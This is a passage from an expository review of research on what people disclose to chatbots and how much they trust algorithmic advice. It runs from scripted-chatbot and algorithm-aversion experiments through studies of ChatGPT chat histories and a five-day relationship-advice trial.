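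The researchers also gave half the chatbots an animated face, expecting it to make students more guarded, but it had no significant effect. The face looped without reacting to what students typed, so it may have added little sense that someone was there. Other designs may have a stronger effect. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, describes a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual cue, especially when it had an introverted personality.

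The 2018 paper also does not report how clever or how human the students thought the chatbot was. Schuetzler and Grimes filled part of this gap in 2020 with studies of 450 people, who found a chatbot with more conversational skill more socially present and more human-like. This supports the researchers' explanation, but does not show whether students held back because the chatbot seemed more competent or because it seemed more human.

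### Lying to a chatbot

Experiments on lying offer indirect support. Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitating Natural Conversational Agent Interactions*, showed students 12 pictures and had a chatbot ask about each one. For three of them, the screen told the students to lie, for instance by describing a sickly dog as happy. One version of the chatbot asked follow-up questions based on the students' answers, while the other asked a fixed list of questions.

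Lying usually takes time, because the liar has to invent something and check that it sounds right. *The effect of conversational agent skill on user behavior during deception* (Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney, 2019) analysed 55 students and found that those who lied to a fixed chatbot took longer to reply and paused more, while those who lied to a responsive chatbot kept their timing steady. The researchers had predicted this from a theory of deception between people, which holds that liars control their behaviour more closely when the other party can react. The study also found that a more skilled chatbot led users to behave more strategically, which made their lies harder to detect.

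People seem to have treated the responsive chatbot as something that might catch them lying. This is close to fearing its judgment, but not the same, since a student told to misdescribe a dog has nothing to be ashamed of. The instructions in the 2014 experiment also said that the chat partner might be human. The responsive chatbot seemed much more human than the fixed one, so some students may have controlled their timing because they suspected they were lying to a person.

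*Beyond Words* (Richardson and Schuetzler, 2024) returned to disclosure and found a different result. Participants read descriptions of chatbot conversations instead of talking to a chatbot themselves. Relevant replies generally made people more willing to disclose, but not those who tend to slant their answers or are particularly sensitive. This would fit with the drinking experiment if most people enjoy a good listener until the subject becomes embarrassing. But the relevant chatbot in 2018 appeared to reduce disclosure, while in 2024 relevance only failed to increase it among the people most likely to hold back. People reading a description may also misjudge how they would feel if a chatbot asked them the question.

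Before language models, the evidence that people confide less in a cleverer machine came largely from one experiment with 114 chatbot users, where the result was statistically significant for one of two questions about drinking.

### When the chatbot was really a person

If fear of judgment matters as much as the Ellie experiments suggest, people should disclose more whenever they think they are talking to a machine. Annabell Ho, Adam Miner and Jeff Hancock tested this in 2018. Participants discussed either a personal worry or their schedule for the day with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a human, based only on how the partner was labeled. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that every partner was human, because chatbots could not yet respond well enough to emotional disclosures.

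Labelling the conversation partner a chatbot or a human made no detectable difference to how much people disclosed, or to how much better and more understood they felt after discussing a worry. This counts against a general advantage for machines. It also suggests that people do not hold back when a supposed chatbot replies as well as a person, although the experiment did not test a chatbot that replied less well.

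But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on companion chatbots, reports a sample of 98 people, or about 49 for each label. With groups of that size, researchers would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about half the time.

Ho's and Gratch's studies also differed in whether participants thought they were being watched. Gratch and colleagues told people that a stranger in the next room was watching them on a screen, which is enough to make most people self-conscious. Ho's participants typed their worries in an online chat where nobody could see them. Much of people's fear of a human listener may come from being seen, which doesn't happen in a text chat with either a person or a machine.

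People sometimes say they would rather confide in a human. *Comparison of disclosure/concealment of medical information* asked 148 Germans in an online questionnaire how willing they would be to reveal medical information. They were more willing to tell a physician than a chatbot, but no more likely to conceal things from one than from the other. This fits the idea that people confide in doctors because doctors can use the information, although the respondents were only predicting their own behaviour.

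### Machines that do not gossip

S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim proposed a reason for confiding in machines that is unrelated to embarrassment. They call it the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. For example, a travel agent could copy down a customer's card number or mention the customer's holiday to a friend, but many people assume that a booking program would do neither.

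Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people use a chat agent to find a plane ticket. The agent presented itself as either a human or a machine, and it asked for a credit card number after returning the flight details. Participants were more willing to give the number to the machine. The difference came from people who already believed strongly that machines are trustworthy, while the others responded similarly to both agents. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants reported only whether they intended to give the number, so the study measured willingness rather than disclosure.

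Nobody is ashamed of having a card number, so fear of judgment can't explain why people would rather give theirs to a machine. The machine heuristic can't easily explain why a student would admit to getting drunk more often after duller small talk. Both fear of judgment and the machine heuristic may influence what people tell a chatbot about their health, because that information can be embarrassing and also harmful if misused.

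The two explanations lead to different predictions about better chatbots. If people hold back because they feel judged, they should tell less to a chatbot that converses well. If they confide because machines seem secure, conversational skill should matter only when it makes them forget that they are talking to a machine. They might even trust a program more if it seemed highly competent but was plainly a machine, because people who expect machines to be reliable could expect a better one to keep data safer. Sundar and Kim's experiment cannot confirm this, because it varied whether the agent seemed to be a machine, not how competent it seemed. Sundar did advise designers who want trust to make it clear that no human is involved.

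He also warned that the belief is easy to exploit. A booking program may not be trying to get a customer's money, but the people who run it might be, and a criminal could build a friendly machine agent to collect card numbers.

Some customers do think about the people behind the machine. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that consumers trusted a brand less after disclosing information to its artificial intelligence than after disclosing it to a human. They link this lower trust to how many others people imagine will see their information, and to a sense of exploitation. Being asked about a brand brings the company to mind, which may not happen when someone buys a plane ticket through a program on a screen. A company can also do far more with personal information than a travel agent who might gossip about it.

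## Taking advice from machines, 2015 to 2023

The second half of the asymmetry claim, that a machine influences people more when it seems competent, resembles an older finding about human sources. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students on a Yale history course four short articles on current controversies. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

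Hovland and Weiss compared students' opinions before and after reading, and subtracted shifts away from an article's position from shifts towards it. The net shift was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, although students learned the facts about equally well from both. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, with net shifts of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with a source they distrusted. If the same happens with machines, a low opinion of a machine may protect people from its bad advice only for a while.

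The main analysis covered only 61 students, and it did not separate competence from good intentions. A student could have thought Pravda was well informed about submarines and still expected it to lie. Later experiments on machines came closer to isolating competence, because few people suspect a statistical formula of lying.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. They had to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model, described in the instructions as sophisticated, made predictions from the same details. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone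 then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Seeing their own larger errors did not similarly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant. It appeared again in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

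This supports the second half of the asymmetry claim. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, and that drop statistically explained part of their reluctance to use it.

However, people overestimated the model's accuracy, so underrating it does not explain why they avoided it. The model earned $1.78 from ten predictions, which means it came within five percentiles about 18% of the time. People who had skipped the first stage guessed 47%, and those who had watched the model guessed 28%. They also guessed that about 33% of their own predictions would be that close, when only about 14% were.

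The same three researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A chatbot that revises its answer when a user objects might give people a similar sense of control, although these experiments did not involve chatbots.

### Seeing only the advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight, and could guess again. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from people in an earlier study. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move up nine pounds for an algorithm and six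 for people.

Similarly, people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than from a person when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers, who on average predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

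The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm was right. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants who had not seen any predictions either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose some of it when they see them make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make errors.

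People's opinion of their own ability also affects how much they rely on advice. In another of Logg's experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine a bonus in the airline task. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over themselves. A further experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, they largely ignored it, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's as a result.

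The type of task also affects whether people want an algorithm's help. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective. Subjectivity cannot be the whole explanation, since Logg's participants followed an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction. Medical studies often compare the algorithm with a doctor, and preferring a doctor to a computer is different from preferring a stranger to one. Someone who asks a smart speaker about ibuprofen late at night may have no doctor available.

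These differences give little reason to expect that people generally prefer either humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation*, a more recent article, reports that people choosing between the two in a range of settings were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Logg's labels, like many experiments on disclosure, compare a machine with people rather than with a less competent machine. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effect of perceived competence more directly in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They varied a model's stated accuracy on data kept out of its training, and also how accurate it proved to be when participants used it. They measured trust through questionnaires and by how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's.

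Yin and colleagues found that stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what people observed. This is some of the best evidence that perceived competence shapes how users are influenced, because a stated figure can change how competent a model seems without changing its advice. But participants could compare predictions with outcomes, which people often cannot do with everyday advice. A user who avoids ibuprofen on an assistant's recommendation will probably never find out what would have happened if they had taken it. An assistant's reputation may therefore influence people for longer than a stated accuracy figure did in the experiment.

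### A toddler or a trained professional

Khadpe's travel-booking experiments tested how descriptions of a conversational system affect people's willingness to use it. Customer-support workers posed as a bot, and participants compared trips to New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose flights and a hotel. Across two experiments, 260 people were assigned to talk to the supposed bot. In a third, another 80 only read a description of it.

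The researchers were testing two theories of how expectations affect experience. According to assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expect, so an impressive description should improve their opinion of a bot. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it differs from their expectations, so the same bot should look better after a modest description.

| Average rating out of 5 | Described as less able | Described as more able |
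|---|---|---|
| Would try it, after only reading about it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Would cooperate with it, after only reading about it | 1.58 | 2.80 |
| Would keep using it, after talking to it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Would cooperate with it, after talking to it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Descriptions that suggested high competence attracted people who had not yet used the bot. People who had used it gave higher ratings when it had been described as less competent, for example as a toddler rather than a trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues therefore concluded that contrast theory holds for competence.

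The results for warmth fit assimilation theory better, though only in part. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot when its description suggested warmth (4.23 against 3.85), and they typed more to it, an average of 101 words against 82. But the description did not reliably change how warm they found the bot after using it.

After using the bots presented as more competent, people still rated them above the midpoint of every scale. These bots also exceeded expectations, though by much less than the bots presented as less competent. Ranjay Krishna, one of the researchers, therefore overstates the result in Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* when he writes that people will view an agent negatively if it projects high competence, however competent it really is.

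The advantage may also depend on an extreme description. In the second experiment, which used five descriptions of increasing competence, willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 for the young student, the recent graduate and the trained professional. The smaller differences are uncertain because each description had only about 20 people. People may also have liked the toddler partly because the idea of a toddler booking flights is amusing.

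These results are consistent with the claim that people are influenced more by a machine that seems competent, although they appear at first to contradict it. The order of perceived competence had reversed by the time people finished talking to the bot, so both before and after the conversation, people were more willing to cooperate with the bot that seemed more competent at the time.

The questionnaire measured how likely people said they would be to cooperate with the bot or help it, which is different from relying on it. It did not test whether they would follow the bot's advice when it conflicted with their own judgement.

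The experiments did not measure disclosure. The researchers used software to sort participants' words into categories, including emotions and references to oneself, and found no significant differences between the descriptions. This is little evidence about confiding, because people have few reasons to reveal secrets while booking a flight. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought agents with female voices were friendlier but less intelligent, and disclosed more to female agents. The asymmetry claim predicts this, but the agents' perceived friendliness could explain it just as well.

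The paper suggests that designers attract people with a competent image and then lower their expectations, for example by having the agent introduce itself as a trainee. Companies that followed this advice would have a commercial reason to make capable assistants seem simple, which could make the worrying case more common.

### What people think a machine wants

Descriptions can also change people's beliefs about a machine's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues had people talk to a mental health chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Everyone used the same chatbot, but beforehand each participant read either that it was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives.

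Most people in the first group later said the chatbot was caring. But Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of those who had read that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service thought it malicious. Pataranutaporn suggested that people may be biased towards positive judgements, or may want to evaluate the AI for themselves. A pleasant conversation may also outweigh a warning. In Khadpe's first experiment, people who had read a cold description expected little warmth from the bot (2.71), but rated it 3.50 after talking to it, even though the workers were told to keep their replies emotionally neutral.

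Participants who thought the chatbot cared also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Although participants were randomly assigned what to read, this comparison groups them by what they came to believe, which makes it weaker evidence. A good conversation could have produced both the belief and the high ratings.

Beliefs about an AI can also affect what people do. *From robots to chatbots* describes a study using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer. People made more generous offers to an AI opponent when they saw it as intentional and emotional. With a language model, such changes can reinforce themselves. The researchers told MIT News that a description of an AI changes how people behave towards it, which changes how it responds. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may write more openly and receive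 warmer replies, which would seem to confirm the description. The researchers also warned that others could use such descriptions to deceive people about an AI's motives.

Motives are central to the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. They argued that people gradually learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and use this knowledge to decide how to respond when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until he realises that the assistant earns commission and starts to see the compliment as a sales tactic. People often resist once they notice a tactic, but under the model they may also go along with it, perhaps because they wanted the product anyway.

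Friestad and Wright were writing about human persuaders, but their model implies that people may not recognise an attempt to persuade them when it comes from a machine that seems too simple to have aims. If a kitchen speaker that normally sets timers recommends a brand of painkiller, its owner may hear the recommendation as information rather than advertising. The owner would then resist it less than a recommendation from a salesperson, or from a machine that seemed clever enough to have a strategy.

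This is the opposite of what research on source credibility would suggest, but both effects could occur together. People might give a simple machine's advice less weight because they doubt its ability, but also examine it less carefully because they do not suspect a motive. The overall effect would depend on which was stronger, and could vary with the subject. A low opinion of the speaker's medical knowledge might protect someone who asks it about drug interactions. It might offer less protection to someone who asks which brand of painkiller to buy, because few people think that choice requires much expertise.

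No experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly. Hovland and Weiss cite an earlier study in which viewers who thought an Army film was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought its purpose was to inform. But as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged, people who are suspicious of films may be harder to persuade in general. Pataranutaporn's experiment avoided this problem by assigning the warning at random, but most people who received it did not come to believe that the chatbot was malicious. The experiment also varied the chatbot's supposed motives, not how simple it seemed.

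A direct test would give everyone the same recommendation from a machine that seemed either simple or sophisticated, then measure whether people noticed an attempt to persuade them and how much their opinions changed. Participants would also need to be asked about the company behind the machine, because people who think the machine has no aims of its own may still suspect that its manufacturer wants to sell them something.

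## What people tell language-model assistants, 2023 to 2026

In the experiment that asked students about drinking, they seemed to admit less to a chatbot that followed the conversation than to one that ignored what they typed. Language-model assistants follow a conversation far better than either of those scripted chatbots did. If people become guarded when a machine seems to understand them, we would expect them to keep embarrassing things from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

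*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 300 users and found personal data in more than half of the conversations about mental health and in 51% of those about health in general. People do, then, confide in fluent chatbots, but this does not refute the claim that they confide more in simple ones, because the same users might have told a simpler chatbot even more.

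A direct test of how perceived competence affects disclosure would have a chatbot that seemed clever and one that seemed simple ask people the same questions, but researchers mostly varied other things.

### Changing the listener

Four experiments show how much the listener's identity matters. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which researchers introduced the same chatbot as either a person or a machine. *Digital Confessions* (2024), from Tilburg University, compared a chatbot with a human. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi et al., 2026) asked people to imagine describing their symptoms to a doctor or a medical chatbot. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* compared a chatbot that promised to forget its users with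 one that promised to remember them.

| Experiment | People | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by Dolan | 22 | The same chatbot, introduced as "Sam", a human research assistant, or as "Chatbot D12" | Longer answers to Sam, though most people suspected that both were chatbots |
| *Digital Confessions* | 286 | Human or chatbot, with high or low empathy | No difference in how intimate people said their disclosures were |
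| Alsaad and colleagues | 373 | Doctor in person, doctor by computer, or chatbot | Average willingness to disclose of 4.78, 4.23 and 3.85; no difference in how uninhibited people felt |
| *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing* | 127 | A chatbot that said it would forget, or one that said it would remember | No overall difference in comfort; people who thought chatbots intelligent felt closer to the chatbot but wrote less |

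Three of these experiments compared a supposed machine with a supposed human, and none found that people disclosed more to the machine. In the 1990s, people disclosed more to computers than to interviewers, but these experiments differ too much from the older ones to show that the difference has disappeared.

The 22 people in the experiment with Sam talked to both versions, in random order, about topics such as health, work and social life. They wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling. A capacity to act is close to competence, so this result is slight evidence against the idea that people confide more in a machine that seems simple. But the human name changed many other things besides perceived ability, and the chatbot followed a fixed script, so the experiment is weak evidence about fluent conversation. Because participants met both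 versions, they could also have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

The result also depends on how one measures disclosure. People wrote less to Chatbot D12 than to the chatbot with a human name, but their answers to D12 contained stronger emotions, both positive and negative.

People in the Ellie experiment were more afraid of being judged when they thought humans were observing them, but Sam had the opposite effect. This may be because nobody thought Sam could see them, and because Sam asked about fairly neutral subjects rather than guilt. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that almost everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot. If so, people responded to a human name without feeling watched by a human.

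*Digital Confessions* measured trust and fear of judgement separately. People feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more. They reported equally intimate disclosures to both, possibly because the two differences cancelled each other out. However, how anonymous people felt directly affected how intimate their disclosures were, while fear and trust did not. This does not fit well with the explanation that people open up to machines mainly because machines do not judge them.

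### An imagined consultation

Alsaad and colleagues asked participants to imagine a consultation about mental health, a subject that people have good reason to hide. The consultation began with a patient feeling cut off from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?", which doctors ask to check for psychosis. The script was the same for everyone, but one group saw it as a phone chat with a doctor, another saw it as a phone chat with "MindGuideBot", and a third imagined the doctor in the room.

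In this study, people were less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to the doctor in person, by 0.93 points or about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the phone screen was 0.37 points, which could easily be chance. The results therefore support the paper's conclusion that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans only when the human is in the room. People were also less willing to disclose to the doctor on the screen than to the doctor in person, so the screen itself may explain part of the chatbot's disadvantage. Adjusting for age and gender changed none of these conclusions.

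Even the comparison between the two phone chats is doubtful, because many people who saw the doctor's chat apparently did not believe they were talking to a doctor. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had talked to a machine, they gave an average of 5.12, not far below the 5.92 for the chatbot.

The researchers also measured disinhibition, the feeling of being less constrained by what the listener might think. It did not differ reliably between the three groups, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain why people preferred the doctor in person. The researchers suggest that people did not trust the chatbot or worried about their privacy, but did not measure either. Participants also only predicted what they would say, and had no problem of their own that a chatbot could help with.

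### Thinking that chatbots are intelligent

The experiment on forgetting and remembering addresses perceived competence more directly. Before the first conversation, its 127 participants rated their agreement with the statement "I believe chatbots can be intelligent" on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with feeling 0.32 points closer to the chatbot, enjoying the conversation 0.40 points more and wanting to continue it 0.45 points more, but also with writing 7.4 fewer words. Participants wrote about 77 words on average, so a two-point difference in agreement corresponds to writing roughly a fifth less.

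Shorter replies could mean that people hold back from a machine they think is clever, as the asymmetry claim predicts, or that they expect it to understand them without much explanation. The researchers did not read the replies, partly because they had told half the participants that the chatbot would not keep them. They therefore could not say whether the shorter replies revealed less. The paper reports no similar link between belief in the chatbot's intelligence and how honest or comfortable people felt.

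The link is also only a correlation. People who think chatbots are intelligent may use them more and may have learned to type short requests. Their belief was about chatbots in general, not the one they talked to, which mostly asked prepared questions and used a language model only to write the acknowledgements.

Two earlier experiments that the same paper cites suggest the opposite. In one, people were more willing to disclose to an agent that played a mentor than to one that played a servant. In the other, a more formal conversational style encouraged disclosure about health. A mentor presumably seems more competent than a servant, and a formal manner may suggest professional skill, although a mentor might also seem to care more.

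The promise to forget mattered most when the chatbot asked personal questions early. If it asked about loneliness in the first session, people felt more comfortable with the version that said it would forget them (5.92 against 5.20 out of 7). If it asked about books, music and cooking first and about loneliness a day later, the difference in comfort was no longer reliable. In that order, people enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the chatbot that said it would remember (5.70 against 4.77). This fits Moon's earlier finding that it helps to work up to intimate questions.

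### Five days of advice about relationships

Seeing what happens as people get used to an assistant takes more than one short conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included what they valued in a relationship, how they showed affection and where they set boundaries.

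The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The plain version started afresh each day. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. Everyone had completed a long questionnaire beforehand about topics such as personality, health and recent life events, but only the survey version received a summary of the person's answers.

After each session, people rated how competent the chatbot was, how close they felt to it and whether the conversation had been "intimate or deep". The researchers also had Google's Gemini split each message into separate statements and count those that disclosed the person's feelings, opinions, experiences or personal facts. "I work as an accountant" would count, for example. On a sample of 65 messages, Gemini's counts differed from those of two human raters about as much as the raters' counts differed from each other,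 or slightly more.

| | Rise per day with the plain version | Extra rise per day with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rated competence | 0.14 | No reliable difference |
| Closeness | 0.15 | No reliable difference |
| Intimacy or depth, as people rated it | 0.11 | No reliable difference |
| Disclosures counted | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Perceived competence and disclosure therefore rose together. The daily rises in counted disclosures add up to about 0.6 by the fifth day with the plain version and 1.0 with memory, from an average of around three. The extra rise with memory is less certain than the general rise because it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests. The difference in average counts between the memory and plain versions (3.34 against 3.04) was also not quite statistically significant.

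People who used the memory version did not report deeper conversations than the others. The groups also did not differ on a final questionnaire about whether they had discussed things such as their deepest feelings or what they felt guilty about. People may have told the memory version more without noticing, or they may have told it more without revealing anything they considered intimate. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences, and the counting method gives an opinion about punctuality the same weight as an admission of an affair.

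The trial does not show that perceived competence causes disclosure. The researchers did not vary competence, and over the five days people also became more familiar with the chatbot, felt closer to it and moved on to new topics. Disclosure could also raise perceived competence, since someone who explains a problem more fully will probably get better advice and then think more highly of the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues give a similar warning about closeness and disclosure, which also rose together.

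The memory version seems to have drawn more disclosures than the plain version, but its competence ratings rose no faster. Something other than perceived competence must therefore explain the extra disclosures. The simplest possibility is that when a chatbot mentions yesterday's argument with a sister, people respond with an update.

Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the asymmetry claim. If people confided less as a machine seemed smarter to them, disclosure should have fallen over the week unless something else raised it. Familiarity could have masked a small effect of that kind.

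### Preferring the chatbot's advice

At the end of the trial, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking anyone else. On a seven-point scale, adjusted for how they had felt at the start, they were 0.62 points less comfortable asking friends, 0.66 less comfortable asking experts such as therapists, and 1.26 less comfortable asking acquaintances. Using the survey version of the chatbot weakened this preference. People who used it were 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than those who used the plain version, and perhaps slightly more comfortable asking friends. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of facts is more obviously a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person.

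The comparison has two weaknesses. Before the trial, the question was about AI chatbots in general, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, but afterwards it was about the chatbot people had just used for five days. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much people's comfort with friends and experts would have changed anyway.

Agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI also rose, by 0.74 points, compared with 0.17 points for seeking advice from it. Many people probably already thought it acceptable to seek advice from AI, which would leave less room for that rating to rise.

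After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the plain group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey. The memory version had no stored information to use yet, so the researchers suspect that its instructions on how to personalise replies put people off. Willingness then rose in all three groups.

On the last day, the researchers offered people a bonus for thinking of valid uses for a paperclip. An AI assistant suggested 20 uses, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. People who had used the version with memory accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible ones on average, which is little evidence of misplaced trust.

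### What ordinary conversations contain

The people in the trial were paid to discuss their relationships, so the donated ChatGPT histories better show what people say when they choose the subject. European data protection law lets people request the data a company holds on them. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request their data and share it. They analyzed about 756,000 exchanges from January 2023 to October 2025, each made up of a user's message and ChatGPT's reply.

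Most of these users had no reason to expect that researchers would read their messages, so they are unlikely to have written for an audience. But people with the most to hide may have refused to take part or deleted conversations before donating. All the donors had at least 100 conversations each, so less frequent users may behave differently.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each exchange by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant that carries out tasks, an adviser or a companion, and by whether the message contained personal data. Personal data appeared in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations. It appeared in over 35% of companion-style exchanges, compared with 18% to 20% of the other two types.

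Part of that gap may come from the method. Role-play made up 43% of companion-style use, so some of the personal data may belong to invented characters. A message about a user's feelings is also more likely to look like companion-style use, so the labels for personal data and ChatGPT's role aren't independent. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o labeled personal data correctly 79% of the time and ChatGPT's role correctly 72% of the time.

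Most disclosure happened outside companion-style exchanges, which were only 14% of the total. Based on the rates above for each role, about three quarters of the exchanges with personal data took place while people were using ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. More than half of the conversations about job applications and drafting emails contained personal data. Someone who asks for help with a covering letter has to say where they have worked, and probably doesn't think of this as confiding.

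Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken conversations and 14% of other conversations. Speaking may encourage people to treat it as company, or people who want company may choose to speak. Either explanation would matter for a kitchen speaker, which people use mainly by voice.

Disclosure also became more common over time. In the early months, 60% to 70% of active users revealed something personal. The share began to climb after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and eventually passed 90%. Users also revealed a wider range of information. GPT-4o was more capable than its predecessors, so people may disclose more to more capable models, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

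However, someone who sends more messages in a month is more likely to reveal something in at least one of them, even if they are no more open. GPT-4o also brought new voice features, and ChatGPT increasingly wrote as if it were a person, for instance by saying it was glad or sorry. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges where it wrote this way and in 20% of those where it did not. ChatGPT also suggested where the conversation should go next more often. About 60% of conversations in which users followed such a suggestion contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which they ignored it. A rise in perceived competence is one of several possible causes, and the researchers did not measure it.

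Conversations about mental health are harder to study because people may not want to share them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 artificial ones instead. They had Anthropic's Claude play users whose backgrounds came from an American health survey, with instructions to write briefly and treat personal details as private. They then used a separate model to try to recover each user's background from the conversation. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it found at least one sensitive fact about mental health, such as a history of counselling, that the simulated user had either stated or only hinted at.

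Longer conversations did not reveal more, and neither did conversations in which the simulated user was more distressed. Overall, the simulated users disclosed about as much as patients in real counselling transcripts, which makes the conversations more believable. But patients expect confidentiality from a counsellor, and a model playing a reserved person may disclose more than a real reserved person would. The study therefore shows how much such a conversation can reveal, but it does not measure how much real users choose to disclose.

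### Less fear, or more to gain

People may tell fluent chatbots so much because they have stopped fearing that a machine will judge them. They may also feel uneasy but accept it because they think the chatbot understands their problem and can help. Both reasons could apply to the same person, and which matters more could depend on the topic.

There is some evidence that people have little fear of being judged by chatbots. People in *Digital Confessions* feared judgement less from a chatbot than from a human, and some people who talked to the chatbot that promised to forget said they felt less judged. But low fear did not reliably lead to more disclosure in these experiments, and there was no sign in the imagined medical consultation that chatbots made people less inhibited. These studies also do not show that fear has fallen since the scripted chatbots, because none measured it the same way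 at different times.

The evidence for usefulness is somewhat stronger. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,388 people from a representative Dutch panel. Participants imagined having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and taking their questions, or a letter from their doctor or psychologist, to a chatbot. They then rated the benefits and risks of using it, and how likely they would be to share information such as their medical data.

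People who saw more benefits were more willing to share, and people who saw more risks were less willing, but the link with benefits was more than twice as strong. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived benefits went with a rise of 0.46 standard deviations in willingness, while the same increase in perceived risks went with a fall of 0.18. Perceived benefits overlap with perceived competence, since a chatbot that cannot answer medical questions offers few benefits to someone who is ill, but the two are not the same. As in any survey of this kind, people who like chatbots may simply give favourable answers to every question. Average willingness was low, at 2.61 out of 5.

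People were about as willing to share information about sensitive conditions as about less sensitive ones. Embarrassment may not govern what people tell a chatbot, or chatbots may remove the embarrassment. The survey cannot separate these explanations because respondents were not asked what they would tell a human. Beets and colleagues cite a 2021 study that offers some support for the second explanation. Its participants thought chatbots the least acceptable source for medical consultations, but found them more acceptable when the condition carried a stigma.

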